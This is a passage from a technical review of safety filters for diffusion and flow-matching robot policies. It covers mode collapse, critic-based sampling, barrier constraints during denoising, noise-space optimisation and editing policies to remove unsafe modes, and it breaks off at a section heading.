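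The candidates also have to come from the policy. For most of their tasks, Tabbara and colleagues instead generate 100 variants of the policy's single proposed action by adding random noise, then choose the variant closest to that action that the critic accepts. In the steering example, small variations on +0.2 would never reach −1.0, so this method is a sampled version of the nearest-action correction.

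### Whether a trained policy still has a second mode

All of this assumes that $p$ is not close to zero. Chi and colleagues reported that their diffusion policy pushed the T-shaped block round the left side about as often as the right, but later studies have questioned how often policies show such variety.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared flow-matching policies with networks of the same architecture that predict a single action. The two did about equally well on most of 28 benchmarks. They then sampled many action chunks from different starting noise in situations where several actions should be equally good, such as when the block lies exactly on its axis of symmetry. The chunks formed a single cluster. In another test, the robot executed the average of 64 chunks. If half the chunks had gone left and half right, the average would have run into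 the block, but success on that task fell only from 97% to 95%.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations are too sparse. Two people rarely record different actions from nearly the same camera view, so the network can learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. The policy's actions then vary across situations, but new noise in the same situation changes them little.

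Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, estimated how many modes demonstrations contain by clustering the action chunks recorded in similar states. With chunks of 30 actions, the average was 1.0 for the T-shaped block and no more than 1.23 for any of the five simulated benchmarks. For a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, the estimate was 2.27. On the surgical task, a network that predicts a single action averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. However, a policy that had collapsed to one grasp during training still succeeded in 85% of runs, so a high success rate does not show that a policy has kept multiple modes.

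Sparse data cannot fully explain why a policy favours one mode. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies on perfectly balanced data, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image. The policies differed only in their random seeds. The T-shaped block started half a turn from its target, so turning it either way was equally good. On average, a policy used its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied with the seed. Two policies for a real humanoid robot always used the same arm, although half the demonstrations showed the other one.

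When Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with a formula computed directly from the demonstrations, the same sampler produced both directions about equally often, so the sampling procedure did not cause the imbalance. From 256 draws of noise, the formula reproduced 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained networks reproduced 2.6 on average. They attribute this difference to the random pairing of chunks and noise in training. Chunks from the two modes look alike once noise is added, so the network learns to predict something in between, and small chance variations in training then push it toward one mode.

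Their remedy changes only how chunks are paired with noise samples. After an initial period of ordinary training, an algorithm matches the chunks in each training batch with the noise samples so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The less-used direction then appeared in 35% of the runs with the T-shaped block, and both humanoid policies used each arm half the time. But success fell from 75% to 60% on one humanoid task and from 100% to 90% on the other. In a simulated task with four modes, the recovered mode succeeded in only 40% of attempts, so a mode recovered this way may be safe but still fail often.

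The evidence for collapse is strong for the T-shaped block, where ten separately trained policies behaved alike, and weaker for the humanoid, with one policy per task. This evidence contradicts the even split that Chi and colleagues reported. Training length may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues found that their policies concentrated more on one mode as training went on. Pan and colleagues leave open the question of collapse in policies trained on many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave it open for large collections of real robot data.

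In the bag-of-sweets task, the unfiltered policy lifted the bag safely in 3 of 20 trials from the mixed start, so it could produce both safe and unsafe modes. If each chunk had the same 15% chance of being safe, 19 draws would include a safe one 95% of the time. But small differences between the camera images, rather than the sampling noise, could have decided which end the arm grasped, and then drawing again from the same image would not help. From the consistently unsafe start, every unfiltered trial ended in a spill, so sampling might never find a safe chunk, whereas LatentCBF's corrections led to a safe lift each time.

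A builder can estimate $p$, the probability that a sampled chunk is safe, by holding one camera image fixed, drawing 300 chunks from the policy and counting the safe ones. If none are safe, $p$ is below 1% with 95% confidence. The builder has to run the test in several situations and repeat it after every retraining, because a new random seed can change which mode the policy samples more often, from the safe one to the dangerous one.

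### Choosing before the modes have parted

The probability of a safe proposal also changes during a task. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sampled several chunks at every step of 500 simulated runs of π0 and measured how much the network's internal representations of them differed. The chunks were nearly the same during most of a run, for example while the arm moved through free space. They differed strongly only at a few moments, such as just before a grasp. *DIVER* uses this measure to focus training on those moments for its verifier, which scores the proposals. The verifier raised task success by up to 13.6% compared with executing a single sample.

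A safety filter that samples has to act at those same moments. Once the gripper has closed on the wrong end of the bag, nearly every action chunk the policy proposes will lift it. In the five-state bag task, a threshold of zero blocks the arm only after the lift has begun, when the policy has no safe alternative left to propose. A threshold of 3.5 rejects the grasp itself, so a policy that sometimes reaches for the open end could succeed, provided the critic scores the open-end grasp above 3.5. A sampling filter therefore works better with a stricter threshold than a switching filter would need.

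### How selection multiplies the critic's errors

A filter that keeps drawing until something passes gives its critic many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the critic accepts every safe chunk and a share $m$ of the unsafe ones. The probability that the first accepted chunk is unsafe is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{(1-p)\,m + p}.$$

With $m = 5\%$ and $p = 0.3$, about 10% of the accepted chunks are unsafe. With $p = 0.01$, the share rises to 83%, because nearly all the proposed chunks are unsafe and those the critic wrongly accepts outnumber the safe ones. A filter that checked a single chunk and stopped the robot if it failed would execute an unsafe chunk less than 5% of the time in both cases. To keep the unsafe share of accepted chunks below 1%, the critic must accept at most 0.43% of unsafe chunks when $p = 0.3$, and at most 0.01% when $p = 0.01$.

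The formula assumes that the critic's errors are independent from one chunk to the next. If the critic misjudges the whole unsafe mode, for instance because the bag is of an unfamiliar make, it accepts the first chunk from that mode and sampling stops. Best-of-N selection, like the optimisers described earlier, favours chunks that the critic overrates.

Published tests of such verifiers measure task success rather than safety, but they show how much a poor ranking can hurt performance. In *EVE*, Ali, Patlin and colleagues (2025) ran π0 on four simulated tasks, and it succeeded in 72.2% of runs by itself. The average fell to 9.9% when the sampled actions were ranked by V-GPS, a value function trained on 175,000 demonstrations. In this pairing, the ranking did worse than choosing at random among π0's proposals. Their own system, which uses vision-language models, reached 76.2%. It saves time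 by consulting those models only when consecutive chunks disagree with each other. This is a poor trigger for safety, because a policy that has collapsed to a dangerous mode proposes it consistently.

Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, had more success with a simple geometric score. A vision-language model uses the first camera image to draw the path that the gripper should take. At each decision the policy proposes five chunks, and the robot executes the one that stays closest to this path. They report average gains of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real arms. Proposing more than eight chunks brought no further improvement. The largest gain in simulation came on the hardest task for the policy, perhaps because its proposals varied more there. However, the path stays fixed for the whole run, so a hand that enters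 the scene later does not affect the score. Zhang and Shah also acknowledge that selection cannot produce an action that the policy did not propose.

### Changing modes between chunks

A policy that keeps several modes can switch between them at every new chunk. *SEAM* (2026) explains that consecutive chunks start from independent noise, so they can follow incompatible strategies even when the camera image has hardly changed. Without a filter, the vehicle in the example would change mode at 42% of chunk boundaries if it sampled repeatedly from the same view.

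When there are two safe routes around an obstacle, a filter could alternate between approving pieces of the left route and pieces of the right one. If the critic predicts future safety correctly, the robot still has a safe way out after each piece, but it may waver in front of the obstacle until its time runs out. This is a different kind of stall from those in the earlier sections.

*IMLE Policy* (2025) draws a batch of chunks and selects the one closest to the previous chunk where the two overlap in time. It periodically drops this rule so that the robot does not keep following a bad route. Bidirectional decoding (BID) also accounts for how good the plan is further ahead, according to a survey of such methods in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026). Other methods influence how the policy generates the chunk. Real-time chunking makes each new chunk continue from actions the robot is already certain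 to execute, according to *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026). *WarmPrior* (2026) draws the starting noise from a distribution based on recent motion, and the width of that distribution sets the balance between consistency and variety.

Keeping actions consistent with the previous chunk can make a robot less safe. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* warns that relying strongly on the past can carry an error forward after a faulty chunk or a sudden change in the scene. A filter should therefore check safety first and compare only the accepted chunks with the previous one. If a hand has just blocked the robot's route, none of the accepted chunks will resemble the old plan, and the system should skip the comparison for that step.

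### One optimisation over all the modes

Instead of sampling, a filter can search for the most probable safe trajectory. The predictive filters described earlier stay close to a single reference. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, replace the reference with a mixture of $M$ normal distributions, one for each manoeuvre the policy is considering:

$$P(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m).$$

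Here $x$ is a whole trajectory of states, $\mu_m$ is the average trajectory of mode $m$, $\Sigma_m$ describes the mode's spread and $\alpha_m$ is the mode's weight. At every step the filter minimises $-\log P(x)$ over all trajectories that obey the vehicle's dynamics and avoid the obstacles. The result is the peak of the conditioned distribution rather than a random sample from it. In the steering example, the best solution is −1.0.

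The solver may not find it. If the search starts near +0.2, it can end at +0.6, because the safe values just beyond +0.6 are all less probable. Solvers of this kind find the best point nearby, and Jun and Joa say that theirs is not guaranteed to find the best one overall.

Jun and Joa tested the filter on a simulated car in a parking area with four goals, two on the left and two on the right. A run counted as a success if the car came within 1.5 metres of any goal in 50 seconds without a collision. At the start, the modes leading to the right had the highest weights. A wall blocked the right side in one of the two layouts. They compared their filter with one that follows only the mode with the highest weight, and with one that corrects each mode separately and executes the result with the highest predicted return. Each figure is the number of successes in 50 runs.

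| Layout and planning horizon | Highest-weight mode only | Each mode separately | All modes in one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side blocked, 1 second | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Right side blocked, 2 seconds | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Right side open, 1 second | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Right side open, 2 seconds | 50 | 17 | 49 |

No filtered run ended in a collision, so the filters differed only in how often the car stalled. With the right side blocked, the car stopped near the wall under the first filter, while the new filter turned it left without an explicit rule for changing modes. With the right side open and the longer horizon, following one mode worked just as well, so the new filter's benefit comes from cases where the preferred mode is impossible.

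The filter that treats each mode separately also had the left-hand modes available, but it still failed in every blocked run. Jun and Joa attribute this to its selection rule, which predicts the return only one or two seconds ahead and so misses the value of a longer detour. A better rule might have removed much of the difference in performance, so the experiment doesn't show that the modes must be combined in a single optimisation, although combining them does save time. With four modes, the single search took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the 100-millisecond limit, while the separate searches took 237 and 351 milliseconds in the two layouts.

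The four modes came from four policies that Jun and Joa had trained separately by reinforcement learning, one for each goal, so all the modes were guaranteed to exist. A diffusion policy offers no such guarantee, and it doesn't supply the averages, spreads and weights of its modes either. A builder would have to draw many chunks, group them and fit a normal distribution to each group. With nine draws, a mode with weight 0.3 would be missed about 4% of the time.

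The filter also doesn't constrain where its plan ends, so the next search isn't guaranteed to find a safe trajectory. The obstacles were stationary, and the filter had their exact positions.

### A performance bound that does not apply

Jun and Joa also give a theorem that limits how much performance the filter can cost:

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{2\bar\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

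$J(\pi)$ and $J(\tilde\pi)$ are the average discounted returns of the policy without and with the filter, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\epsilon$ is the most that any action can be better or worse than the policy's average action in the same state. The theorem assumes that the divergence $D(\tilde\pi\,\Vert\,\pi)$ is at most some finite $\bar\delta$ in every state.

The filter breaks that assumption, because it returns a single trajectory. In the steering example, suppose the filtered action follows a normal distribution around −1.0 with standard deviation $s$. Its divergence from the policy is approximately

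$$\ln\frac{1}{0.3} + \ln\frac{0.05}{s} + \frac{s^2}{2\cdot 0.05^2} - \frac12.$$

This is 1.2 for $s = 0.05$ and 3.0 for $s = 0.005$, and each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3. As $s$ approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit and the theorem no longer constrains the loss. Jun and Joa use the same shrinking distribution to derive their objective. The growing term is the same for every trajectory there, so it doesn't affect which one is best, but it remains in the bound.

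A filter that drew its actions from the conditioned distribution would satisfy the assumption, with $\bar\delta$ equal to the largest value of $\ln(1/p)$ over all states. The theorem's bound would still be of little use. Each step loses at most $\epsilon$, so no filter can make the total discounted loss exceed $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem improves on this limit only if $\bar\delta$ is below about 0.00005. The policy would then have to propose a safe action at least 99.995% of the time in every state, so it would have little need for a filter.

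The measured returns do not show how much the filter itself reduces performance. The unfiltered policies averaged 528, while the car with the filter and the longer horizon averaged 366 in the blocked layout and 360 in the open one. But Jun and Joa measured the unfiltered policies without obstacles, so the difference includes detours that any safe driver would have had to make. Comparing the filtered car with a controller trained in the same obstacle layouts would show how much of the loss comes from the filter.

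## Enforcing safety while the action is being generated

Selecting among finished action chunks fails when the policy never generates a safe one. A safety method can instead change a chunk while the policy is still turning noise into actions. The network can then use the remaining denoising rounds to fit the rest of the motion to the change.

### Changing a single round

Let $\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{k-1}$ be the chunk that an ordinary denoising round, as given in the first section, would produce from $\mathbf{A}^k$. A flow-matching step fits the same notation. Guidance subtracts the gradient of a cost $c$ that rises near danger:

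$$\mathbf{A}^{k-1} = \hat{\mathbf{A}}^{k-1} - w\,\nabla c(\mathbf{A}^k).$$

This takes one extra gradient per round, but it does not guarantee that the finished chunk is safe. If the strength $w$ is too low, the network makes the chunk unsafe again in later rounds. If $w$ is too high, the chunk leaves the learned distribution and the task fails.

Ideally, $-c$ would be the logarithm of the probability that the chunk will be safe once generation has finished. With the right scaling, an exact network and small steps, guidance would then sample from the policy's distribution conditioned on safety, which is the smallest change that makes the policy safe. But engineers usually only have a cost for the chunk in its current state, and that cost doesn't account for how the remaining rounds will change the chunk.

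Projection replaces the chunk with the nearest one in the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\mathbf{A}^{k-1} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{A} \in \mathcal{C}} \lVert \mathbf{A} - \hat{\mathbf{A}}^{k-1}\rVert^2.$$

*Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) projects the chunk onto $\mathcal{C}$ after every update, including the last, so the finished chunk lies in $\mathcal{C}$ whenever the solver finds a permitted point. Simple joint limits form a convex set, so the solver finds the nearest point quickly. The free space around an obstacle is not convex, so the search can be slow and may end at a point that is only locally the nearest. Projection can also move the chunk far from the learned distribution, because it enforces the final limits in early rounds, when the chunk is still mostly noise.

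A barrier constraint adds the smallest correction $u$ that stops a barrier function $B_k$ from falling too fast:

$$\min_u \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad B_{k-1}(\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{k-1} + u) \ge \alpha\, B_k(\mathbf{A}^k).$$

This is the condition from the section on optimisation-based filters, with rounds of generation in place of control steps. If $B_k$ starts positive and every round meets the condition, $B_k$ is still positive after the last round. A linear approximation turns the problem into a small quadratic program.

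### SafeDiffuser and its successors

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added barrier constraints to diffusion. Its planner generates a path of future states, and a quadratic program corrects them in every round. The path starts as random noise, usually outside the safe set, so the constraint first has to bring it inside. In the simplest version, the violation shrinks by at least a fixed share each round. At 5% per round, less than 1% of the violation would remain after 100 rounds, but up to 60% could remain after the ten rounds that π0 uses.

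The simplest version can also trap a path. If a state lands on the wrong side of an obstacle early in generation, it cannot cross back, even if the rest of the path runs along the other side. Xiao and colleagues therefore added two versions that loosen the constraint at first. One adds a slack term whose weight falls to zero, and the other starts with a looser limit and tightens it on a schedule until it reaches the true limit at the end.

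They compared the methods on planning paths through a simulated maze. A negative constraint value means a violation:

| Method | Simple constraint | Complex constraint | Task score | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.98 | −0.89 | 1.02 | 0.007 |
| Clipping states to the limit | about 0 | −0.76 | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| Guidance | −0.79 | −0.98 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| Barrier with moving limit | about 0 | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.107 |

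Guidance halved the score and still violated both constraints. The barrier met both, but its score is not clearly better than clipping's, since the standard deviations are almost 0.8. The barrier also made each round 15 times slower. With the maze planner's 256 rounds, one plan would take about 27 seconds instead of two. Constraints do not always reduce performance, since the barrier raised the average reward from 0.65 to 0.93 in a simulated arm task with joint limits.

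Later work extended the idea. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024), by Mizuta and Leung, adds Lyapunov functions, which must fall as the robot approaches its goal, and plans among moving obstacles. It uses the barrier and Lyapunov functions as a reward for guidance, so it does not keep the hard safety guarantee. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), by Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, plans for several robots at once and gives some slightly more responsibility for avoiding others, which helps to prevent deadlocks. In *D-SafeMPC* (2026), Sayar, Daş and colleagues combine guidance with a model predictive controller that refines the trajectory in every round. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulation and on a real Franka arm.

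### Limits that tighten as the noise falls

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, develop the moving limit further. Let $h(\mathbf{A})$ be at least zero for permitted chunks. Their barrier function adds a slack $r_k$:

$$B_k(\mathbf{A}) = h(\mathbf{A}) + r_k.$$

The slack starts large enough to permit the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the last round. Suppose the constraint limits the roughness of a motion to 1.5 and the initial noise has a roughness of 11.5. If the slack starts at 10.1 and shrinks linearly, the limit starts at 11.6, falls to 6.55 halfway through, and reaches 1.5 at the end.

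In each round, the software estimates how far the ordinary update would fall short of the barrier condition:

$$b = \alpha B_k(\mathbf{A}^k) - \left[h(\mathbf{A}^k) + \nabla h^\top(\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{k-1} - \mathbf{A}^k) + r_{k-1}\right].$$

If $b$ is positive, it adds the correction $u = b\,\nabla h / \lVert\nabla h\rVert^2$, and otherwise it changes nothing. This formula is quick to compute. The software generates the random noise itself, so it can choose each round's correction after drawing the noise, unlike a controller that must act before a gust of wind arrives. The guarantee can therefore cover every sample rather than only the average.

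However, the guarantee assumes that every round meets the exact condition, while the software enforces a linear approximation of it. Gadginmath and colleagues give no bound on the accumulated error, though they saw no violations in any finished sample.

SafeDiffuser's moving limit already worked in much the same way. Gadginmath and colleagues describe SafeDiffuser as pushing aggressively to meet a deadline, but that does not fit the moving-limit version. They add the per-sample guarantee, the simple formula, and an explanation of why early corrections do less damage.

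### Why early corrections are cheap

If a round adds noise with standard deviation $s$ and a correction shifts the result by a fixed distance $d$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shifted and original distributions is $d^2/(2s^2)$. A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02 when $s = 0.5$, but 12.5 when $s = 0.02$. Because the noise shrinks during generation, the policy could easily have produced the shifted chunk by chance in an early round but almost never would near the end.

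The paper adds up the values from this formula to bound the total change to the policy's distribution, but the proof has a gap, because the formula holds for a shift chosen before the noise is drawn and this method chooses it afterwards. The method moves every violating chunk exactly onto the linearised limit, a surface that the original sampler hits with probability zero. The divergence between the two sampling processes is then infinite, so the sum cannot bound it. The formula is still a good guide to when corrections do the least harm. It doesn't apply to flow matching without random noise, where Gadginmath and colleagues minimise the size of the correction instead.

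They also compared four schedules for the slack on an image-generation task, using one draw of noise. The error is the largest difference in any round between the barrier's actual value and its linear approximation:

| Schedule | Slack left halfway | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 7.4 |
| Mild exponential | 32% | 10.0 |
| Strong exponential | 18% | 5.8 |
| Cubic | 12.5% | 22.7 |

Gadginmath and colleagues' comparison of schedules doesn't support their recommendation to keep the error small by tightening early. They describe the cubic schedule, which had the largest error, as tightening late, but by their own formula it has removed more slack than the others by the halfway point.

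The correction has to continue to the end of generation, as another of their image tests shows. Switching it off for the last 5% made no visible difference, but switching it off for the last 30% lost fine detail that the constraint required. When it was off for the last 60%, the image clearly broke the constraint.

### A smoother push

For the robot test, Gadginmath and colleagues applied the method to a published diffusion policy that pushes the T-shaped block in simulation. The constraint limits how sharply the motion may change from one waypoint to the next:

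$$h(\mathbf{A}) = 1.5 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\lVert a_{s+1} - 2a_s + a_{s-1}\rVert^2,$$

where $a_s$ is a waypoint and $S = 15$. Over 100 episodes, the unfiltered policy broke this limit 14 times per episode on average. With the constraint, there were no violations and the average reward stayed at 0.92. Generating a chunk took 63 milliseconds instead of 47, which is fast enough for the task's ten decisions a second. A faster sampler with only ten rounds needed 5 milliseconds, but it broke the limit 19 times per episode.

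This shows that the method can enforce a simple limit with little downside, but the limit restricts jerky motion, not collisions. The limit defines a convex set, so projecting the finished chunk onto that set once would also satisfy it. The robot test does not compare the two approaches, so it cannot show whether correcting actions during generation preserves task performance better than correcting them afterwards.

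Avoiding collisions would require a model that predicts where the actions take the robot. A hazard like the bag of sweets would also need a learned constraint, and early results with such constraints have been poor. When Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers as barrier functions, the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe, so the filter did nothing.

### Searching over the noise

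Some newer policies turn noise into a finished chunk in a single pass, so there are no intermediate rounds to correct. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, steer such a policy by searching for better starting noise. Their method, INSPO, never edits the actions themselves. For noise $x$ with $n$ entries, it minimises

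$$J(x) = \sum_j \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j c_j(x)\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{n} - 1\right)^2.$$

The policy turns $x$ into a chunk, a model of the robot predicts the resulting motion, and $c_j$ is positive if that motion breaks constraint $j$. The last term keeps the noise at a typical length. For example, random noise with 32 entries nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. The term penalizes noise of extreme length, but the search can still end in a tiny region of typical-length noise that the policy would almost never draw.

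INSPO starts from 8 to 32 noise draws and improves them in parallel by gradient descent. After a minimum number of iterations, it stops as soon as one chunk meets all constraints over the actions that the robot will execute before replanning. If several chunks qualify, it chooses the one whose noise has moved least. Half of the draws carry over to the next decision. The same search works for policies with many rounds, but every gradient would have to pass through every round.

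Chen and colleagues added obstacles that were absent from training to three simulated benchmarks: pushing the T-shaped block (Push-T), moving a can that must stay upright (Can), and ten tasks with written instructions (LIBERO-Spatial). Each cell below gives the task score or success rate, the share of episodes with a violation, and the average time per decision. Episodes with a violation count as failures. The policies use camera images, and each guidance row uses the guidance strength that gave the highest success.

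| Method | Push-T | Can | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy alone | 13 / 84% / 0.01 s | 6 / 94% / 0.01 s | 8 / 92% / 0.12 s |
| Best of 32 chunks | 18 / 78% / 0.01 s | 4 / 96% / 0.02 s | 14 / 86% / 0.15 s |
| Projection of the finished chunk | 53 / 24% / 0.01 s | 88 / 12% / 0.05 s | 64 / 16% / 11.9 s |
| Guidance, 10 rounds | 64 / 6% / 0.09 s | 60 / 32% / 0.17 s | 62 / 14% / 0.67 s |
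| Guidance, 100 rounds | 64 / 6% / 0.97 s | 86 / 10% / 1.16 s | – |
| INSPO, 32 draws | 67 / 0% / 0.04 s | 88 / 2% / 0.07 s | 82 / 6% / 0.51 s |

Choosing the best of 32 chunks hardly helped, so the policies rarely proposed a safe way around the new obstacles. For Push-T, this fits the previous section's evidence that policies often produce only one mode. INSPO's gains over best-of-32 selection must come mostly from the gradient search.

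On Can, INSPO and projection completed the same share of episodes. The robot stalled in 10% of episodes with INSPO and in none with projection. Violations occurred in one of 50 episodes with INSPO and six with projection, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.11$). The gap in success is larger on LIBERO-Spatial, but those 50 episodes are five runs of each of ten fixed scenes, so they provide weaker evidence than 50 different scenes would.

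Much of the speed comes from the one-step policy rather than from INSPO. On Push-T, the diffusion policy took 0.71 seconds per decision even without steering. On LIBERO-Spatial, INSPO was only slightly faster than guidance, and its decision time had a standard deviation of 0.79 seconds, so some decisions must have taken more than a second. A robot that needs its next chunk by a fixed time would need something safe to do while it waits.

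On a real arm that had to lift a block past an obstacle, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and collided in the other 2. Best-of-32 selection succeeded in 4 and the unsteered policy in 2. The difference between INSPO and best-of-32 is not statistically significant ($p = 0.17$). Chen and colleagues left out projection because it often exceeded their time limit.

### When one constraint matters more than another

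A delivery robot should keep off lawns, but not if the only way to do so is to climb a kerb that would stop it. Guidance usually adds such costs together with fixed weights, so a large enough saving on lawn can outweigh the kerb. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, enforce the order directly. Let $g$ be the cost with priority and $f$ the preference. Each update moves the trajectory against the direction

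$$d = \nabla f + \lambda\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\phi - \langle\nabla f, \nabla g\rangle}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\right).$$

Here $\phi \ge 0$ is the rate at which $g$ must fall, and it reaches zero when $g$ does. Suppose $\nabla f = (1, 0)$, $\nabla g = (-1, 1)$ and $\phi = 0.5$. Following the preference alone would increase $g$. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.75$ and $d = (0.25, 0.75)$, which lowers $g$ at the required rate and still lowers $f$. A fixed weight of 0.25 would let $g$ rise.

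Jia and How then apply the same order to 16 candidates. They first keep those whose $g$ is within a small tolerance of the lowest, then narrow these to the ones with nearly the lowest $f$, and finally to those that make the most progress.

In 60 simulated deliveries, repeated three times, the method raised the average number of successes from 44 to 56 and cut the distance driven on lawns from 9.2 to 2.6 metres per delivery. The best fixed weights gave 51 successes and 6.3 metres. The method's drives were longer, averaging 37 metres instead of 27. In LIBERO manipulation tasks, a tuned fixed weight did equally well, probably because the costs vary less from one task to the next, but the ordered method was easier to tune. In a simulated obstacle course, it succeeded in every run with any setting of its main parameter from 0.1 to 1,000, while a fixed weight did so only at 1.

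If the steps are small, the method keeps $g$ from rising, but it does not guarantee that $g$ reaches zero. In the delivery test, Jia and How made all the corrections after the last denoising round, because later rounds partly undid corrections made earlier. The results therefore support ordering the costs, but they are not evidence for correcting actions during generation.

### The robot may not follow the plan

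All these methods constrain the plan, but the robot's actual motion can differ from it. In the LIBERO tests, Jia and How first predicted the arm's motion by adding up the hand movements that π0 commanded. This gave 315 mm of movement per chunk, but the arm moved only 98 mm because its controller carries out only part of each command. A filter using that prediction would steer around obstacles the arm would not reach, and could misjudge those close by. Jia and How scaled the predictions to match recorded motions, which reduced the typical error at the end of a chunk to 19 mm. They then widened the safety margins enough to cover 90% of the remaining errors.

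Methods that make the smallest possible change need such a margin most, because they tend to leave the plan exactly on the limit. In Chen and colleagues' Push-T test, the projected waypoints were collision-free, but the robot still hit an obstacle in about a quarter of episodes. The researchers attribute these collisions to motions along the edge that the controller could not follow precisely.

Ravish and colleagues therefore run a second filter on each movement just before the robot executes it, and call this step essential. If such a filter receives up-to-date positions, it can also react to a hand that enters the workspace after the policy has generated its action chunk.

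### The edge of the unsafe mode

Corrections during generation can also miss a safe mode. In the previous section's steering example, the nearest-value correction moved the steering from +0.2 to +0.6, which the policy almost never chooses, rather than to the safe mode at −1.0, which has a weight of 30%. A projection, a barrier constraint and a cost based on the distance to safety would all push a sample near +0.2 toward +0.6 too.

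Correcting early in generation can help, because the samples are still spread over both sides of the forbidden interval. A correction may then push some of them left, where the network can carry them to −1.0. Once a sample has settled near +0.2, each correction pushes it right. Ideal guidance would push left from the start, because it accounts for where the chunk will end up, and nearly all the policy's safe chunks are near −1.0.

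A designer who knows the safe alternatives can also include them in the constraint. In an image test, Gadginmath and colleagues required the picture to contain either of two windows. The sampler settled on one within the first few rounds, and which one varied with the noise. For the bag of sweets, the designer would have to describe each acceptable grasp in advance.

Searching over the noise changes which option is closest. Suppose the policy turns a single noise value into a steering value, with larger noise giving larger steering. Moving from +0.2 to +0.6 then requires a change in noise of about 7.7, while reaching −1.0, in the other mode, requires only 0.9. The local gradient still points towards +0.6. But INSPO starts from several random draws, and with eight there is a 94% chance that at least one already leads to −1.0. INSPO would choose that draw because its noise has hardly moved.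 Success here would come from the random draws, so best-of-N selection would succeed just as often.

A mode that is good for one chunk can still lead to a dead end later. In three of Jia and How's 180 deliveries, the robot moved onto low-cost ground and then could not climb back onto the pavement to reach the door. They conclude that avoiding such traps requires guidance with a longer horizon than the policy's own proposals.

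## Removing an unsafe mode by editing or retraining the policy

All the methods so far leave the policy's weights unchanged. If the safety layer has to intervene constantly, it is better to change them, provided someone can identify the unsafe mode and label demonstrations or recorded runs by mode. The closed-end grasp of the bag meets both conditions. Editing the weights can't remove the hazard of a hand entering the workspace, because that isn't a mode of the policy.

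### Retraining without the unsafe demonstrations

The most direct method is to delete the demonstrations of the unsafe mode and train a new policy on the rest. This requires the original data and a full training run each time the definition of "unsafe" changes. It also discards any general information about the task in the deleted demonstrations, such as how to approach a bag.

*Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses retraining as the reference for judging a method that needs fewer resources. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot pushes an object past pillars by one of four routes. A policy trained on all the demonstrations completed 86% of runs, while policies trained on a single route completed 75% on average. The drop may be due to the smaller amount of training data or to chance.

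### Redirecting the policy with a temporary classifier

Behaviour uncloning edits a trained policy so that it stops using an unwanted mode. Wang and colleagues' method, MoRE (mode redirection), starts with samples labelled by mode, each consisting of an observation and an action chunk. It trains a small classifier to recognise the mode from what the policy's network computes for a sample, then freezes the classifier and updates the policy to minimise

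$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{wanted}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{unwanted, gated}}\Big[-\ln \sum_{i \in S} q_i(x;\theta)\Big].$$

The first term, the retain loss, is the policy's ordinary imitation loss on demonstrations of the wanted modes, and it preserves the policy's skill. The second term is the redirect loss, where $S$ is the set of acceptable modes and $q_i$ is the probability the classifier assigns to mode $i$. If the classifier gives the open-end grasp a probability of 0.6, the redirect loss is 0.51, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The weight $\gamma$ is only 0.002 or 0.005.

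For a diffusion policy, the classifier takes as input the observation and the clean action chunk that the network predicts from a noisy one. For π0.5, it takes 2,048 numbers from the vision-language part of the network, before the flow-matching part has generated any action. The redirect loss is therefore computed without π0.5's actions and can influence them only indirectly.

The gate leaves out an unwanted sample if the classifier gives that sample's mode a probability of 0.5 or more. Once the gripper has closed on the wrong end of the bag, pushing the network towards an open-end motion would only make its actions worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the gate in a task with a wall, the success rate fell from 81% to 73%.

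With only two modes, an unwanted sample passes the gate only if the classifier already favours the wanted mode. When a start consistently leads to unsafe behaviour, as one does in the bag task, the classifier could probably predict the closed-end grasp from the first image. The gate would then exclude the samples that most need redirecting. Wang and colleagues do not test such a case.

The edit takes fewer than 500 training steps. Afterwards the engineers discard the classifier, and the policy runs at its original speed.

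### How close the edit comes to retraining

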